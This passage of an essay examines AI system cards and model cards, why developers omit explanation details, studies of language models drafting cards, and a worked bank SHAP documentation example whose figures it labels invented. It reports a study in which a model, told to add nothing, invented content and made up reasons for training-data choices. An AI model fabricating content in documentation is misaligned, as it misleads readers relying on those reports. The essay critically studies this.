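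Readers can notice this problem only because OpenAI published both findings. Six days after releasing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Such statements of limits help people know where to stop relying on a result, as does a note that a formula holds only for single changes to a loan file.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic bases its case for the model partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, an earlier model it had judged to pose very low alignment risk (risk from a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The company says Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning properties. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on Anthropic having judged the earlier model correctly. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic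 reported increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Some system cards also contain evidence from inside the model. Mamirov and colleagues note that Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 covers interpretability studies as well as tests of behaviour. A reader can take such a study as evidence of understanding if, as in the Dallas experiment, the researchers altered the model and the result could have proved them wrong.

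System cards can also be written for general readers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe 22 that Meta wrote to explain systems such as those that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram. The cards cover the signals these systems use and the settings people can change. Someone who wants to see fewer posts of a certain kind would probably learn more from one of these cards than from a long report on safety tests.

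### Seeing a system is not knowing it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people too readily assume that anyone who can see into a system will understand it and can hold its makers to account. An organisation can hide what matters by publishing so much that nobody finds it. Disclosure achieves little if its readers have no power to act, and a description of a system can soon be out of date. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the people and institutions involved in it, as well as inside it.

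The Astra card shows how documentation can change after publication. OpenAI revised it on three days in September 2026, correcting results from a misconfigured health test and adding appendices on other products. Anyone who had saved the original version had some wrong figures, but OpenAI listed the changes at the top of the card, so readers could at least see what they were.

None of the ten model cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues read describes how to contest a harmful output, which illustrates the problem of power. If the bank published every weight of its loan network but gave no address for complaints, a refused applicant could inspect the whole network and still have no way to change the decision.

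This argument is only against treating disclosure as sufficient. CK, the woman who was refused a phone contract in Austria, needed information about her score before she could challenge it properly. She also needed a court that could order the credit agency to provide that information.

### Why developers write so little about explanation

The dispute over what counts as an explanation could be one reason developers write nothing, since they may not know what would be adequate. The 26 guidelines offer little help with this. Most cover how a model generates explanations, but apparently none covers whether anyone has tested how good those explanations are.

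But developers also leave out things that nobody disputes. Of the ten cards, only one gives the developers' contact details, only one reports an audit, and none discusses trade-offs, such as accuracy against fairness. The dispute over explanation cannot be why contact details are missing, because everyone agrees on what those are. Whatever the reason is, it may also be why developers leave out explanations.

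Secrecy does not account well for the omissions in these cards. The developers had already let anyone download the models' parameters, and describing how they tested an explanation would have revealed much less. Secrecy probably matters more for their training data, and for companies that sell access to a model without releasing it. Even those companies could publish how often an explanation matched the model's behaviour without revealing the model itself.

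Mamirov and colleagues argue that documentation is expensive because it takes dedicated staff and cooperation between teams that usually work separately. They did not measure the cost, and some additions, such as an email address, cost almost nothing. Cost better explains the lack of tests with users, which require time and participants.

An explanation based on weak incentives fits more of the evidence. Most documentation is voluntary, and Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that some developers treat model cards as marketing, though they did not ask any developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the range. It interprets this as a sign that these companies want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher.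 AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, so a company can evidently disclose much more if it makes the effort.

Interviews suggest one more cause, which is that practitioners may not understand the purpose of the questions in a documentation template. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Amy Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company and had them answer questions from a template for describing datasets. The practitioners wanted documentation that was tailored to their projects and largely automated. They did not see how the questions related to the responsible use of AI. The study covered only datasets at one company, but people who write model cards may have the same difficulty. Someone who does not know why a template requires an explanation cannot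 easily judge what to include.

Incentives therefore probably explain most of the missing documentation. The dispute matters more when developers do write something, because each can choose what "interpretability" means. Its effect may become clearer once the AI Act's documentation duties apply to uses such as credit scoring. If developers then write long files but describe different things under "general logic", the dispute will be the likely cause. Researchers could find out sooner by giving some developers a blank section headed "Explainability" and others a list of specific questions. If the second group wrote more, and their answers were easier to check, vagueness would be part of the problem.

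### Cards drafted by language models

If cost is an obstacle, language models could do some of the writing. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write cards for 48 models from the developers' files and papers. A panel of language models then checked every section and found no errors in 26 of the cards and one to three incorrect sections in each of the other 22.

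These figures are less reliable than they look. One of the two main judges was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the cards, and a third model decided only when the two disagreed. When a set of files was too large, the judges saw only the files that the card cited, so they could have missed contradictions in the others. Toma and colleagues did not check by hand whether the reported errors were real. The judges looked for false statements, and a card without any can still omit something important.

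People did check the results of a simpler task, in which an earlier Gemini model rearranged existing cards to fit a standard template. Despite instructions to add nothing, it invented or misread something in 147 of 1,440 sections. Errors were most common in the sections on intended users and on ethics, each with errors in 15 of the 48 cards. In some cards, the model also made up reasons for the choice of training data. An invented reason is worse than an empty section because readers can't tell that the real reason is missing.

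In a larger test, *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,541 sets of a paper, its code and its Hugging Face page, and produced a reference model card from each set. Ten language models then tried to write the same card from the paper alone. The best one left out 21% of the fields in the reference cards, and also giving it the other sources made almost no difference.

Language models also produced the reference cards. Two human experts rated a sample of 100 from 1 to 5. One gave averages of about 4.4 and the other about 3.7, and both preferred the edited cards to unedited drafts. The best-performing model had helped build the reference cards by selecting passages from the sources, which may have given it an advantage. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating machine-written cards as drafts that people must review.

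Language models can reduce the work of writing documentation, but someone still has to find out what goes in it. If the bank never tested its explanations, there is no test result to copy. The draft should then leave that result blank, and a reviewer should check that it does.

### A documentation entry that people can check

Suppose the bank's documentation includes, under the heading "Explainability", the sentence "This model is explainable via SHAP." Software can calculate or estimate SHAP values for practically any model, so the claim gives readers almost no information about this one, and no test could show it to be false. Readers cannot tell which form of SHAP the bank used, what it compared each applicant with, or whether anybody has checked the results.

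The bank could write the following instead. All the test results are invented.

| Heading | What the bank writes |
|---|---|
| Question answered | How much each feature contributes to the gap between an applicant's score and the score of a file with ordinary values. We use the interventional form of SHAP. The values do not show what an applicant would gain by changing one feature, so we run the changed file and tell her the new score. |
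| Audience and purpose | Refused applicants who want to find a mistake in their file or qualify next time. The explanation is not detailed enough for an audit. |
| Faithfulness test | In 1,000 refused files, we reset one feature at a time to its ordinary value. Resetting the feature that SHAP ranked first raised the score most in 910 files. |
| Stability on retraining | We trained 24 more networks, all equally accurate, on the same loan records. For 180 of the 1,000 applicants, at least one network ranked a different feature first. For 60, at least one would have approved the loan. |
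| User test | We asked 250 people whether a particular change would lead to approval. Of the 125 who read our explanation, 78% were right, compared with 55% of the 125 who did not. |
| Not tested | Changes to three or more features at once. |

For the woman whose file scored 25, SHAP ranks debt first, and resetting her debt also raises her score the most, so her file is one of the 910. Seeing the scores for the changed files would keep her from mistaking her SHAP values for the points she could gain.

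Resetting the features tests whether the SHAP ranking is faithful, because the ranking can fail the test, as it did for 90 files. Checking that the SHAP values add up to the gap between the scores would not have tested faithfulness, because they add up by design. Rudin would object that those 90 applicants cannot know that their ranking is misleading, but the bank can find out by running the same check on each file before sending a letter. When the check fails, the bank can leave out the ranking and give only the scores for the changed files.

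An examiner with access to the network could repeat the faithfulness test. Resetting each of 20 features in 1,000 files takes about 20,000 runs, which a computer can do quickly with a small network. The user test costs more. If the bank cannot afford that test, it should write "not tested" under that heading so that nobody mistakes a missing test for a good result.

Much of this would be harder for a large language model. Developers are unlikely to retrain a model like Astra 24 times to see whether an explanation stays the same, so that line would have to read "not tested". They also cannot name every audience for a general-purpose model. But a bank that used one for loan decisions could fill in most of the entry for that use, including how often the model's written reasoning mentioned a factor that had changed the decision.

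With an entry like this, the bank does not have to settle whether its network is "explainable" or whether one form of SHAP is correct for every purpose, because the entry states which question it answers. The bank also does not have to choose between truth to the model and usefulness to the audience, because the entry reports a separate test of each.

Other disputes remain. Somebody still has to decide whether 910 files out of 1,000 is good enough. The user test measures whether people can predict decisions, which would not satisfy a philosopher who thinks understanding requires a correct inner picture. The entry also does not identify the mechanism inside the network, so an engineer could not use it to choose between competing explanations of the extra penalty for having both low income and high debt. Rudin would also ask why the bank did not use a readable model, and the bank could answer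 by adding the accuracy comparison she proposed.

The applicant may still think the penalty for the combination is unfair. Nobody at the bank chose that rule, so there is no original reason to record. The managers could check whether people with both problems default more often than the two separate penalties would suggest, and publish the answer. They would then have to defend keeping the rule, since measuring the quality of the explanation can't justify it.
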